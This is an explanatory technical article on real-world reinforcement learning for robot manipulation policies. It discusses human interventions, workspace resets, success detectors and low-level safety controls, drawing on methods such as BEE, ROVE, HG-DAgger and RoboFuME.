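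The main disadvantage of training in batches is that mistakes last longer. If a new box policy strikes the edge of the crate once in every 50 trials, it will do so about 19 times in a batch of 960 before retraining can change anything. A learner that updates during operation, as RL Token does, might reduce the behaviour after the first few strikes, but only if the strikes lower the reward. If the box still ends up neatly in the crate, neither method discourages the strikes, and the person watching has to notice the problem.

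Retraining also takes computing time, with each round using an average of about 200 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s and a range of 20 to 520. Many GPUs can share this work, so the delay may be short for a company with a large cluster. Amin and colleagues say they chose batch updates for convenience and consider learning during operation a promising next step. Their system still depends on people to label trials, correct mistakes and reset the scene.

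The choice matters more when many robots share one policy. AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning on a whole fleet's experience to improve a single general policy. What the policy learns from a rare failure on one robot can help all the others. A flaw in the policy can also spread to every robot, so testing a version on a few robots first becomes more valuable as the fleet grows.

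### Physical Intelligence's work after RECAP

Physical Intelligence has continued to learn from deployed robots, but much of that work uses imitation. In February 2026, it reported results with Weave, a partner company whose robots fold laundry. Adding Weave's data to pretraining and then running SFT reduced repeated missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50% per load. Better data coverage can therefore reduce the need for human help without reinforcement learning on the robot. As of late October 2026, RL Token was the only later project that Physical Intelligence described as reinforcement learning in its list of research posts.

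The company released its next general model, $\pi_{0.7}$, in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company found that one $\pi_{0.7}$ model matched the separate $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ specialists on laundry, espresso and boxes. Its training data include labels for the quality and speed of each episode, so it can also learn from failed and slow attempts, much as RECAP does. If the result holds up outside the company's own tests, there is less reason to train a specialist on hundreds of trials per task. Using $\pi_{0.7}$ instead would save less data collection if its own training needed the data from such trials.

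Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced an online service that gives outside developers access to the company's latest models. Developers upload demonstrations, fine-tune a model, test it on their robots and use the failures to decide what data to collect next. After four days of this process, one company, Almond, had its robot smoothing the edges of parts for its own assembly. Like RECAP, the process improves the policy in batches, with a test on the robot between versions. Developers respond to a failure by collecting more data, whereas RECAP also uses the failed trial itself to mark which actions to avoid.

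## BEE and ROVE: what human interventions contribute

Most of the systems described so far had an operator beside the robot, ready to take over. RECAP marks the operator's corrections as good actions by default, and EXPO-FT learned more slowly without corrections. A takeover can serve three purposes. It can prevent harm, for example when the arm is about to drive a connector into the edge of a socket. It can save a trial when the robot is stuck, for example when the gripper is hovering in front of the socket. The operator's actions also become training data for a situation that the policy reached by itself.

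A single takeover doesn't always do all of this. Jerking the arm away from a glass prevents harm but is a poor example of how to pick one up. Guiding a stuck plug into its port gives the learner a useful example even if nothing was at risk. The intervention rate counts both kinds of takeover, so it doesn't measure how often the robot was dangerous.

Much of the human effort probably goes into freeing stuck robots. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. With HIL-SERL, operators controlled the arm for 34.3% of the steps. *UniIntervene* then added a network that estimates the robot's progress and takes over when the estimate stops rising. The network finds a similar situation in past interventions and steers the robot towards a more promising state that followed. The human share of steps fell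 to 14.6%, while average success rose from 81% to 88%.

Software now performed more than half of the rescues the robot needed in these runs. Deng and colleagues still rely on people for rare or unsafe failures that the network can't resolve. This could make the operator's job harder in one respect, because the remaining emergencies come after long uneventful stretches.

### Human-gated takeover

Most of these systems let the operator decide when to take over, an arrangement called human gating. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, developed it for a self-driving car. In the version of DAgger they compared it with, a weighted coin toss at every time step decides whether the human's command or the learner's reaches the car. Drivers can experience this as lag in the steering and overcorrect, which also spoils the training data. HG-DAgger instead gives the driver full control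 until the driver hands it back:

$$\pi(x_t) = g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + \big(1-g(x_t)\big)\,\pi_N(o_t)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the human, $\pi_N$ is the learner, $x_t$ is the true situation and $o_t$ is the part the learner observes. The gate $g$ is 1 when the human judges the situation unsafe and 0 otherwise. The algorithm records the human's actions only while $g$ is 1, adds them to the original demonstrations and trains the policy to imitate both.

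In a small test with a real car and simulated obstacles, a policy trained by behaviour cloning left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither, although Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little driving data for firm conclusions. They also warn that HG-DAgger doesn't suit settings where a person can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

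Robot arms can easily be too fast for this. If a hand moves at 0.25 metres a second and the operator needs 0.4 seconds to notice a problem and act, the hand travels

$$0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.10\ \text{m}$$

before the takeover begins. Braking at 1 metre per second squared adds another 3 centimetres. To keep the reaction distance alone below 1 centimetre, the hand could move no faster than 2.5 centimetres a second. Near a socket with a millimetre of clearance, the operator will usually respond after contact, so protection during the first moments has to come from a gentle controller, a speed limit or an automatic stop.

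The calculation also assumes that the operator is paying attention and wants to act immediately. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had people supervise simulated cars and found that this assumption was often wrong. Some takeovers came late because the supervisor didn't react in time, others because the supervisor waited to see whether the car would recover. Sometimes the supervisor took control too late to prevent a crash.

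Late takeovers also make worse training data. A driver who grabs the wheel just before hitting a tree shows the policy how to avoid the tree, but not how to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid, with a software expert whose delay they could control. With equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger policies trained on long-delay corrections ended episodes early about three times as often as those trained on short-delay ones. An operator who tolerates more risk during training may therefore also get a less reliable policy.

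### How BEE uses corrections

Even prompt corrections vary. Two people guiding a charger into a socket may move it sideways by the same distance but hold the wrist at different angles. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation on a two-armed robot. The spread of the corrections differed by a factor of about three across the seven joints of the arm that the operator corrected. BEE, which AgiBot and South China University of Technology introduced in September 2026, keeps the policy close to the corrections where people are consistent and lets it deviate more where they vary.

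The system builds on RL Token. It freezes a fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$, and a small actor learns changes to the chunks it proposes. When a person takes over, RL Token replaces the stored proposal with the human's commands, while BEE keeps both. A separate *correction model* can then learn how people change a given proposal. For each number $i$ in the chunk, it predicts an average correction $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If the VLA policy proposed $\tilde a_i$, the predicted human action is $\hat a_i = \tilde a_i + \mu_i$, and the actor's own choice $a_i$ must satisfy

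$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

where $D$ is the number of values in the chunk and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 in the phone-charging experiment. Dividing by $\sigma_i^2$ makes a deviation expensive where corrections agree. Within this limit, the actor seeks a high value from the critic and pays RL Token's penalty for leaving the proposal.

Suppose a chunk has only two values, a sideways and a forward movement, and the VLA policy proposes 0 mm for both. People correct the sideways movement by about 2 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. Their forward corrections average 1 mm, with a standard deviation of 2 mm.

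| Sideways | Forward | $\rho$ | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 1 mm | 0 | Yes |
| 2 mm | 2 mm | 0.125 | Yes |
| 3 mm | 1 mm | 2 | No |
| 0 mm | 0 mm | 8.125 | No |

A 1 mm deviation from the predicted human action is acceptable forwards but not sideways. The original proposal violates the constraint by a wide margin because people nearly always move the plug sideways from that position. The constraint helps when a frozen policy makes the same mistake every time.

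The constraint protects the hardware less than it appears to, because it limits only an average. In a phone-charging chunk, which contains 160 values, one value could be almost seven standard deviations from the prediction if all the others matched exactly. Like RL Token's penalty, the constraint applies only during training. A learned weight increases the penalty for violations in states where they persist, but Zhao and colleagues report that the violation rate settled well above zero. They attribute this to new corrections, which keep adding situations where the actor disagrees with the human.

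Agreement between operators is also an imperfect measure of danger. Operators may vary their wrist angle because the angle doesn't matter, or because each is unsure how to avoid a collision. If they pass an obstacle on different sides, the correction model averages their paths, as in the earlier cup example, and puts a wide margin around the average. The method works best when operators' actions vary because several nearby actions are equally good.

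### BEE compared with RL Token and DSRL

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on three real tasks (plugging in a phone charger, hanging a snack packet on a rack and aligning a cloth with a frame) and one simulated task (placing a bowl on a plate). Each method received 90 episodes of robot data per real task and 45 for the simulated one. For BEE and RL Token, about 20 of these episodes were human corrections collected in advance. The table shows, in percent, the success rate over 60 test trials and the share of control steps that a person took over during online training.

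| Task | Base policy | DSRL | RL Token | BEE | Intervention rate, RL Token | Intervention rate, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 90.0 | 93.3 | 58.3 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 12.2 |
| Snack hanging | 0.0 | 13.3 | 21.7 | 85.0 | 62.1 | 17.0 |
| Cloth aligning | 36.7 | 31.7 | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 65.3 |
| Bowl placing (simulated) | 28.3 | 30.0 | 76.7 | 90.0 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Average | 38.8 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 91.2 | 49.0 | 30.5 |

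BEE did best on every task, and on the real tasks it also needed less human control than RL Token. The methods differed most on the snack task. The base policy never succeeded there, so DSRL, which had no human corrections to learn from, had little useful behaviour to select. BEE could learn from people who showed it how to finish. On the cloth task, BEE needed a person to control the robot for about two thirds of its online training.

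When the group trained the actor directly on the raw corrections instead of using the correction model, success on snack hanging fell sharply. Treating all dimensions alike also hurt performance on that task but did not change the success rate on phone charging, where the base policy was already good.

HIL-SERL scored zero on both tasks where the group tried it. The budget was again too small for training from scratch, so an operator controlled the robot remotely more than 90% of the time.

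### When training makes the robot worse

On phone charging, RL Token's success rate fell from 90% (54 of 60 trials) before training to 58% (35 of 60) at the end of the shared budget. With roughly three times as much online data, it rose to 96.7%.

A likely cause is that, while the critic's estimates are still poor, the new actor has to learn to do what the VLA policy could already do. BEE's actor only adds a change to the proposal, which should be an easier starting point. Even so, Zhao and colleagues report that BEE took a few episodes to match the base policy. They also saw RL Token's robot jitter early in training, while BEE's motion stayed smooth. That fits the success rates, but they present it as an observation, not a measurement of force or speed.

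RL Token has no public code, so for this comparison the BEE group wrote their own version and ran it with $\pi_{0.5}$ instead of $\pi_{0.6}$. They also trained it for fewer trials than Xu and colleagues, who used 400 to 1,000 per task. The comparison is therefore better evidence that performance can fall early in training than that BEE would still lead after a full run.

Such a fall matters for safety even if it's temporary, although not every extra failure is an unsafe motion. An operator who has watched the base policy succeed nine times in ten has good reason to trust it, but the policy halfway through training may be much less reliable. A team that stops when its robot time runs out could also end up deploying a worse policy than it started with. Comparing the new policy with the base policy before release would prevent this, but the operator would still have to supervise the intermediate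 versions as if they were new.

Imitation can cause the same kind of loss. On a phone-charging task, DAgger lowered success from 90% to 63.3%, although the operator controlled the robot for only 7.8% of the steps. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, HG-DAgger got worse at a pool shot, and imitating human corrections also made a humanoid perform worse.

### Taking over a humanoid

*ROVE*, which XPENG Robotics and three universities released in June 2026, applies reinforcement learning to a humanoid with dexterous hands. Its policy controls 50 joint values across the body and hands. An operator can't steer all of these with a SpaceMouse, so *ROVE* uses a motion-capture system that copies a person's movements.

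The operator's body has to match the robot's before a takeover can work. If the robot is leaning forward with one hand raised and the operator is standing upright, an immediate switch would make the robot lurch. A takeover therefore has several steps:

1. A supervisor sees a likely failure and pauses the VLA policy.
2. The operator looks through a headset and copies the robot's pose as closely as possible.
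3. The supervisor switches control to the operator, while a filter smooths the change in joint angles.
4. The operator finishes the task.

Pausing works for a robot standing at a table, but a walking robot may fall if its policy stops, and the group says an extension to walking must handle safe intervention. They also remove the pauses from the recordings, so the training data don't show how long it took to get ready.

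Even skilled operators often hesitate, pull the hand back or continue a failing movement before they get used to the robot's pose, and HG-DAgger imitates all of this. On both tasks tested, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, it ended up performing worse than the base policy and often produced hesitant movements.

ROVE separates this period of adaptation from the recovery that follows. As in RECAP, each step carries a penalty of 1 and a failed trial carries a large penalty, here 500. If a person takes over, ROVE applies the large penalty when the operator starts to make real progress. It therefore scores everything before that point, including the operator's fumbling, as part of a failure, and scores the recovery separately.

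The rest of the training resembles RECAP's, except that ROVE uses the value function to judge the operator's actions too. The value function is deliberately optimistic. During training, an outcome better than the current estimate has a weight of 0.7 and a worse one has a weight of 0.3. Suppose the same situation leads equally often to returns of −100 and −500. An ordinary average would be −300, but the optimistic estimate $v$ satisfies

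$$0.7(-100-v) = 0.3(v+500)$$

which gives $v=-220$. Clumsy attempts therefore lower the estimate less, and the robot has to do better than a mediocre recovery to earn a positive mark. The group also trains the value function on 180 videos per task of people succeeding and failing with their own hands, which adds examples of mistakes without the robot having to make them.

Over three rounds of data collection, each adding 69 to 104 episodes, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. The evidence for placing the penalty after the adaptation period is weaker. In an otherwise identical comparison, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered whiteboard success from 65% to 50%, but this is a difference of only three successes with 20 trials per condition.

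People controlled the robot for 25.5% of the episode time on the whiteboard task and 4.53% on the toaster task. *ROVE* attributes the difference to long attempts on the toaster, where operators usually let the robot try three to five misaligned insertions before taking over. The low intervention rate therefore came with repeated failures, any of which might have bent the toaster or strained a finger.

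### Turning corrections into words

*Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses human corrections to teach a robot to respond to spoken-style commands. Its Talk-and-Tweak system, which Xiaomi's robotics company and City University of Hong Kong introduced in September 2025, handles bolts on a table. An operator corrects the arm with a SpaceMouse, and a simple rule describes the correction in words. The rule adds up the movement over five commands, or half a second, and names every direction in which the arm moved more than 1 mm. A correction of 3 mm to the right, 2 mm forward and 0.4 mm up becomes "move right and forward".

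The system's primary actor generates movements from random noise and learns from demonstrations, corrections and rewards. A second actor, the refinement actor, receives the phrase and shifts the noise so that the primary actor moves in the requested direction. This resembles DSRL with an instruction as an added input. Because the rule for choosing the phrase ignores distance, rotation and force, a 3 mm nudge and a 3 cm shove in the same direction produce the same phrase.

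After 101 minutes of online training, with about 15% of the data coming from human interventions, the robot succeeded in all 25 trials of each of three tasks: standing a bolt upright, picking it up and inserting it. Without the refinement actor, the average success rate was 86.7% after 128 minutes. HG-DAgger averaged 25.3% and DSRL 24%.

However, the test allowed an operator to issue commands when the robot went wrong. The 100% result was therefore achieved with a person available to help, and some of the gain from the refinement actor may come from that help. Over longer sequences, the robot completed all 12 operations for four bolts in 5 of 10 attempts. This implies a success rate of about 94% per operation, if every operation was equally likely to succeed and independent of the others.

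Language commands are better suited to correcting a slow misalignment than to handling an emergency, because someone has to notice the problem, choose a direction and express it before the robot responds with another generated movement. During training, the operator could still take over physically.

### What a falling intervention rate means

In most successful runs, people intervene less as training goes on. In HIL-SERL and EXPO-FT, the intervention rate fell to zero, and the final policies then passed their tests. This is good evidence that the policies got better at the task, but weaker evidence that they became safer, because an operator has no reason to interrupt a fast, successful insertion that presses too hard on the socket.

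The operator may also have become more tolerant. Zhu and colleagues model this by assuming that a person takes over when the robot's recent errors exceed a threshold in total, and that this threshold rises as trust grows. Suppose a gripper's sideways errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mm. An operator who tolerates errors of up to 5 mm would step in 32% of the time. If the operator later tolerates up to 10 mm, the rate falls to 5%, even though the policy hasn't changed.

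Waiting longer to intervene also lowers the measured intervention rate. A 10-second correction after 30 seconds of autonomous motion gives a rate of 25%, while the same correction after 90 seconds gives 10%. The robot may have spent the additional minute repeating a bad insertion, as it did at the toaster.

BEE's lower rate on real tasks could have any of these causes. Zhao and colleagues credit its smoother early movements, which would mean fewer awkward situations for the operator to correct. But an operator who expects one method to work better may give it more time. Hiding from the operator which method is running would help rule this out.

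To tell whether the robot has improved or the operator has become more tolerant, a team could show the same operator recordings from early and late in training, in random order, and ask when the robot needed a takeover in each. Zhu and colleagues provide a scale for how late an intervention came: 1 for a minor mistake, 2 for a serious one, 3 for a critical situation, and 4 when the person can no longer prevent the failure. If the number of interventions falls while their average score rises from 1 to 3, the operator is probably waiting longer and letting the robot get closer to an accident.

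## Resets and unattended practice

By the end of training, EXPO-FT's operator no longer had to correct the robot but still had to reset the workspace on some tasks. Dong and colleagues name human resets between trials as a limitation of their system. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which moves reinforcement learning into simulation, lists resets, safety and sample efficiency as constraints on training with real robots. A robot that could reset its own workspace could practise overnight, but nobody would be there to press the stop button.

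### Why a robot can't undo its own trial

Demonstrations usually show how to do a task but not how to undo it. An operator records hanging a light bulb on a nail and stops there, so the policy gets no examples of taking the bulb down. Playing the commands backwards seldom undoes the task. A gripper that pushed a cube across a table can't pull it back through the same contact, and reversing a pouring motion doesn't put candy back in the spoon.

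Failed trials are harder to undo than successful ones because they can leave objects almost anywhere. An engineer can write a routine that pulls a plug out of its socket, but not one that recovers from every way of dropping it. Some failures, such as a broken egg or a snapped flower stem, cannot be undone at all.

Even rare dead ends prevent long unattended runs. If 2% of trials end in one, the robot gets through 50 trials on average before a person has to intervene, and its chance of completing 500 trials overnight without help is about 1 in 24,000. To have an even chance of completing all 500, it would have to reach a dead end in only about one trial in 720.

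### Getting back to the start

The simplest remedy is a *scripted reset*, a fixed routine that opens the gripper, backs the arm away and moves it to a new starting position. An engineer can test the routine in advance, but it works only if the objects are roughly where the engineer expected.

The robot can also learn the reverse task. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), which uses vision-language models to run the practice loop, describes several earlier versions of this idea. Some systems train a second policy to undo what the first one did, while others choose tasks so that one ends where another starts. In one project, a second robot resets the scene for a humanoid and helps keep the humanoid safe.

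*Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy* (Yang, Mark and colleagues, 2023) presented RoboFuME, an early system of this kind. Its policy was pretrained on robot demonstrations but was much smaller than a VLA policy. For each task, the group added 50 demonstrations of the task and 50 of its reverse. The robot then alternated between the task and its reverse, for instance moving a pot from a sink to a drying rack and back. It switched direction when a success detector reported completion, or after 150 steps.

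RoboFuME still needed people to reset the scene, every 15 to 25 trials for cloth and every 30 to 35 for other objects, presumably because small errors accumulated. Training took 30,000 steps, or two to four hours. At no more than 150 steps per trial, that is at least 200 trials, which means at least eight resets for a cloth task and about six for the others. Success at putting a lid on a pot rose from 40% to 95%, and success at moving the pot rose from 35% to 55%.

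A robot may not need to return to the start if it can continue from wherever it ended up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, tested this on simulated robots that learn to drive around obstacles. A collision normally ends the trial and resets the scene. They instead penalized the robot for the first collision, left it where it was and reset the scene only after the second. Success in an unfamiliar environment rose from 74% to 80%. On a physical robot, this extra practice would mean a second real collision.

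A *human reset* is the most flexible, since a person can retrieve the egg or replace the flower, but it takes the most labour.

### How EXPO-FT resets its eight tasks

Dong and colleagues don't report how many trials each task took, but their training settings allow a rough estimate. They chose the number of network updates after each trial to give about one update per 40 commands. The pool shot had one update per trial, so a trial must have lasted around 40 commands, or four seconds. The pool shot's 10,000 commands therefore make up about 250 trials. The table applies the same calculation to the other tasks.

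| Task | What happens between trials | Estimated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up cube | The cube and the arm go to random positions | 65 |
| Insert plug | The plug drops at a random place and the arm moves away | 75 |
| Insert flower | The arm moves to a random position, still holding the flower | 200 |
| Flip egg | The arm returns to its start; a person helps if the egg leaves the pan | 60 |
| Scoop candy | The arm returns to its start; a person helps if candy runs low or too much spills | 50 |
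| Hang first bulb | A person resets the scene | 60 |
| Hang second bulb | A person resets the scene | 125 |
| Pool shot | A person resets the scene | 250 |

In three of the tasks that reset easily, the robot never lets go of the flower, spatula or scoop, so returning the arm also returns the object. A flipped egg can be flipped again, and the pan's rim usually keeps it within reach. The cube's wide range of starting positions made the task hard for HIL-SERL, but it makes resetting easier because almost anywhere the robot leaves the cube is a valid place to start.

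The pool shot has none of these advantages. A successful shot leaves the black ball in a pocket, where an arm holding a cue can't retrieve it, and the ball has to be back on a particular line for the next trial. To reset the light-hanging tasks, someone has to lift the bulb off its nail and lay out the cable again.

Human resets can take much longer than the robot's own movements. Assuming a person needs 15 seconds to set up each pool shot, 250 resets take about 62 minutes, while the robot moves for only 17. The session lasts at least 80 minutes, and the person has to be there throughout. Xu and colleagues' Ethernet experiment had proportionally even more overhead.

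### Letting the model judge its own progress

A robot that resets itself still needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded. Operators often make this judgment themselves. In the single-robot comparison in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), operators label each outcome and sometimes help with difficult segments for 5 to 10 trajectories before returning to labelling.

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, gave the job to the robot's own model. Working at Google DeepMind, they fine-tuned a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on recordings of people using a robot arm to push coloured blocks around a table. The model learned to imitate the operators and also to predict how many steps remained before they reached the goal. If $d(o,g)$ is the predicted number of steps from observation $o$ to goal $g$, the reward for a step is

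$$r_t = d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g)$$

Suppose the robot has to push a blue cube to a green star, and the model predicts that 30 steps remain. If the next push lowers the prediction to 27, the reward is 3. If the push instead sends the cube past the star and the prediction rises to 36, the reward is −6. The trial counts as a success once the prediction is close to zero.

One copy of the model learns to move while a frozen copy calculates the rewards. The learning algorithm makes actions more likely if progress follows them. It discounts progress by a factor of 0.9 per step, so progress 20 steps later counts about an eighth as much as immediate progress. The algorithm discards each batch of experience after using it. This takes more robot time than using a replay buffer would, but Ghasemipour and colleagues chose this approach for stability.

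When a trial ends, the computer picks a new instruction, such as pushing the red moon to the blue cube, and the robot starts from wherever the blocks are. Most arrangements are valid starting states for another instruction. A person resets a table when a block falls off or when nobody has shuffled the blocks for three to five minutes.

Over about 20 hours of practice, the success rate rose from about 62% to about 87%. Practice was far more useful than extra demonstrations. Policies trained on 20% and 80% of the demonstrations started at about the same success rate and improved to about the same level. The practice trials added only about 3% to the number of recordings of this kind of task. The robot also learned to push a plastic banana, which spins if pushed in the wrong place and didn't appear in the demonstrations. After eight hours on two tables, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%.

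Pretraining helped here by making the judge more reliable. In simulation, the group replaced the judge with one trained from random weights, and the policy hardly improved when demonstrations were scarce. A judge whose vision and language parts had been pretrained separately did better, but not as well as the original.

### What one supervisor costs

One person supervised three or four tables during the 20 hours of block-pushing practice. This gave 60 to 80 hours of table time, and each of those hours required 15 to 20 minutes of human time. Collecting demonstrations for the same length of time would have required an operator for every robot.

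The 60 to 80 hours include time when the robots weren't moving. The same processors ran the policy and updated it, so practice stopped during each update. The supervisor still worked the full 20 hours.

The supervisor also had little time to rest. With four tables, each needing a reset every three to five minutes, someone had to reset a table every 45 to 75 seconds. Over 20 hours, that is between 960 and 1,600 resets, not counting extra ones for fallen blocks. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the supervision as minimal, which is fair per robot, but all four together would have kept one person busy.

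### Adding more robots

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a more general judge, VLAC, on over 4,000 hours of recordings, mostly of people. VLAC takes an instruction and two images, and estimates how much closer the task is to completion in the second image. The training labels come from the timing of successful recordings. If a recording has 100 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 60 covers 40 of the remaining 80 frames, so the label is 50%. VLAC also outputs whether the task is done.

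Using these judgments as rewards, a robot learned four kitchen tasks, including scooping rice and unfolding a mat. Its success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 trials. The group then trained several robots together to move a bowl from a tray to a plate, and counted the trials each needed to reach 80% success.

| Robots | Trials per robot | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 325 | 650 |
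| 4 | 147 | 588 |
| 8 | 64 | 512 |

With eight robots, this took 24.6 minutes of robot motion, compared with about two hours with two robots. But a single robot needed only around 150 trials in total, about as many as each robot in the group of four. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the single robot's unchanging background, which made the task easier to learn.

A larger fleet can therefore finish sooner and still need more resets. After every success, the bowl has to go back on the tray. Zhai and colleagues don't say how many people supervised the fleet, but if a person took 10 seconds to reset each trial, the eight-robot run would need about 85 minutes of human work. At least four people would have to share that work to keep up with the robots. The single-robot run would need about 25 minutes.

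*SOP* (2026) compared training on one, two and four robots and found that training time fell roughly in proportion to the number of robots. The total number of trials therefore stays about the same, so people must do about as many resets in less time. AgiBot's fleet of 16 two-armed robots averaged 95% success on eight tasks, but it also learned from human interventions.

People can also choose resets that help the robot learn. In some of Zhai and colleagues' experiments, the operator watched for starting positions where the policy often failed and returned the robot and objects to them. This helped only slightly, possibly because some of the chosen positions were too easy and others too hard. Adding human demonstrations for the difficult cases worked better. Success across the four tasks was 98%, compared with 88% without human help, although each task had only ten test trials.

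### When the success detector is wrong

RoboFuME detected success by giving a vision-language model a camera image and a question such as "Is the cube covered?" Yang and colleagues compared the model's answers with a hand-written check. On the cloth-covering task, the model classified 6.3% of the unsuccessful states as successful and missed 80.9% of the successful ones.

The published error rates imply that only about 15% of the detector's rewards were correct. Successful states were rare, at about 58 in every 1,000. The detector would recognise 11 of them and, with a false-positive rate of 6.3%, wrongly accept 59 of the other 942. On cloth folding, 92% of the rewards were correct.

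The robot still improved at covering the cube, from 60% to 80%. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to an imitation term that kept the policy close to the demonstrations, making it less likely to exploit the detector's mistakes. Without this term, the policy's behaviour got worse during training.

EXPO-FT's rule-based detectors are over 95% accurate. For the cube, the rule checks whether the gripper is partly closed and above a certain height, which suggests that it is holding something. Picking up another object of the right thickness could also satisfy the rule. Dong and colleagues had a person judge the final test trials, so such errors would not inflate the reported success rates, but they could still affect what the robot learned.

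Some outcomes aren't visible on camera. When Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated inserting a peg into a socket, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg was fully inserted, so the simulator had to supply an extra reward. A real robot needs other evidence of success, such as the lights in EXPO-FT's plug task.

A reasonable detector can also become less useful as training continues, so a robot left to practise overnight could end up with a worse policy than it had partway through. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that practising beyond peak performance could lower the success rate, which they attribute to over-optimising predicted progress. Zhai and colleagues report that if their robot went too long without a success, its policy quickly deteriorated and became almost impossible to recover.

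### Practising without an emergency stop

A person watching a robot can notice harm that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose a robot learns that dropping a bowl onto a plate is faster than setting it down. A success detector will accept the drop if the bowl lands upright. The bowl trials in Zhai and colleagues' experiments lasted about 23 seconds, so a robot could run around 1,250 of them in eight hours. If an unattended robot started dropping the bowl after 100 trials, it could do so more than a thousand times by morning. A supervisor would probably stop it after a few drops, or after the first crack.

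An automatic rule could stop practice after ten consecutive failures. A policy that normally succeeds 80% of the time has only about a one in ten million chance of failing ten given trials in a row, so such a run would almost certainly mean something was wrong. At 23 seconds per trial, the rule would stop practice within four minutes of a lost object or a jammed gripper. It wouldn't detect the falling bowl, because each drop counts as a success.

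Sharing one supervisor among several robots also weakens the protection. If each reset takes 15 seconds, a person in charge of four block-pushing tables spends 12 to 20 minutes of every hour resetting tables, and during each reset they aren't watching the other three. This is acceptable when the usual accident is a light block falling on the floor, but it would be much riskier if the robots were handling glasses.

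People also make mistakes during setup. Ghasemipour and colleagues left one experiment out of their results because some operators had set up the tables incorrectly for part of the training, while the robots kept practising and learning from what happened.

Automatic stops are also a problem when nobody is there to respond to them. In RoboFuME's kitchen-sink tasks, trials often ended early because the arm exceeded its torque limit, for example near the edge of the sink. Each stop causes a short delay if a person is present, but an unattended robot can either stay stopped for the rest of the night or restart itself and risk hitting the sink again.

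## Safety layers between the policy and the motors

Several safety layers can sit between a policy's commands and the motors, including the torque limit that kept halting RoboFuME's arm at the sink. The layers nearest the motors react within milliseconds, whatever the policy commands, but measure only the robot's own joints. Layers closer to the policy use cameras or learned models to anticipate collisions, so they fail when the camera or model is wrong.

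### Joint limits, emergency stops and workspace boxes

Every joint of a robot arm has a maximum angle, speed and torque. The manufacturer's controller enforces these limits by rejecting a command or halting the arm, which protects the gears and keeps the joints away from their end stops. Some arms also compare the measured torque at each joint with the torque the motion should require, and stop if the difference is large. This detects a collision only after it has begun, and the threshold has to be higher than the forces of normal work. If plugging in a connector takes 30 N, a limit that permits the insertion also lets the robot press on a wine glass just as hard.

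An *emergency stop* is a button that either cuts power to the motors at once, so that the brakes stop the arm, or slows the arm under power first. It prevents further movement but has no sensor, so someone has to notice the danger and press it. It also doesn't reverse the arm's last movement, so a stopped arm can keep a finger or a cable pinned against the table.

*Workspace limits* are usually a box in software that the gripper may not leave. They prevent the arm from swinging into a wall or a bystander outside the box, but they don't detect anything inside it. The box also applies to only one point on the gripper, regardless of what the robot is holding. If the floor of the box is 2 cm above the table and the robot holds a screwdriver whose tip is 10 cm below that point, the tip hits the table while the point is still 8 cm above the floor of the box.

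### A spring with a limited stretch

A robot that stopped at every touch could never plug anything in. *Compliant control* allows contact but limits its force, by making the hand behave as if a spring connected it to its target position. SERL, the open-source software for robot learning that Luo, Hu and colleagues released in 2024 and that HIL-SERL extends, uses a controller of this kind. The policy sends a new target about ten times a second, and a much faster loop calculates the force on the hand:

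$$F = k\,e - b\,v, \qquad |e| \le \Delta$$

Here $e$ is the distance from the hand to its target, $k$ is the stiffness of the spring, $v$ is the hand's velocity and $b$ is the damping, which resists motion. The important part is the limit $\Delta$. If the policy put its target 10 cm below a tabletop, a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m would normally press on the table with 200 N. If the controller clips the error at 1 cm, the spring force is at most

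$$2{,}000 \times 0.01 = 20\ \text{N}$$

That is about the weight of a 2 kg bag of flour, however deep in the table the target lies.

A softer spring would also reduce the force, but it would make the arm less accurate. To overcome 4 N of friction, a 2,000 N/m spring has to stretch 2 mm, while a 200 N/m spring has to stretch 2 cm, which is too much for a connector. Limiting the policy to targets within 1 cm of the hand would slow the robot to about 10 cm/s at ten commands per second, even in open air. With the clip in the fast loop, the target can be far away, and the spring pulls the hand towards it with a steady 20 N. If the damping is 90 N per m/s, it balances this pull at about 22 cm/s, so the clip also caps the hand's speed.

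The figure of 20 N leaves out the impact. When a moving arm hits something hard, the peak force is roughly $v\sqrt{mK}$, where $v$ is the arm's speed, $m$ the moving mass and $K$ the stiffness of the contact. At 0.22 m/s, with a mass of 3 kg and a contact stiffness of 100,000 N/m, the peak is about 120 N. It lasts only a few milliseconds, but that may be enough to crack a plastic latch. At 0.05 m/s the peak would be 27 N, so a robot that works near fragile parts needs a speed limit as well.

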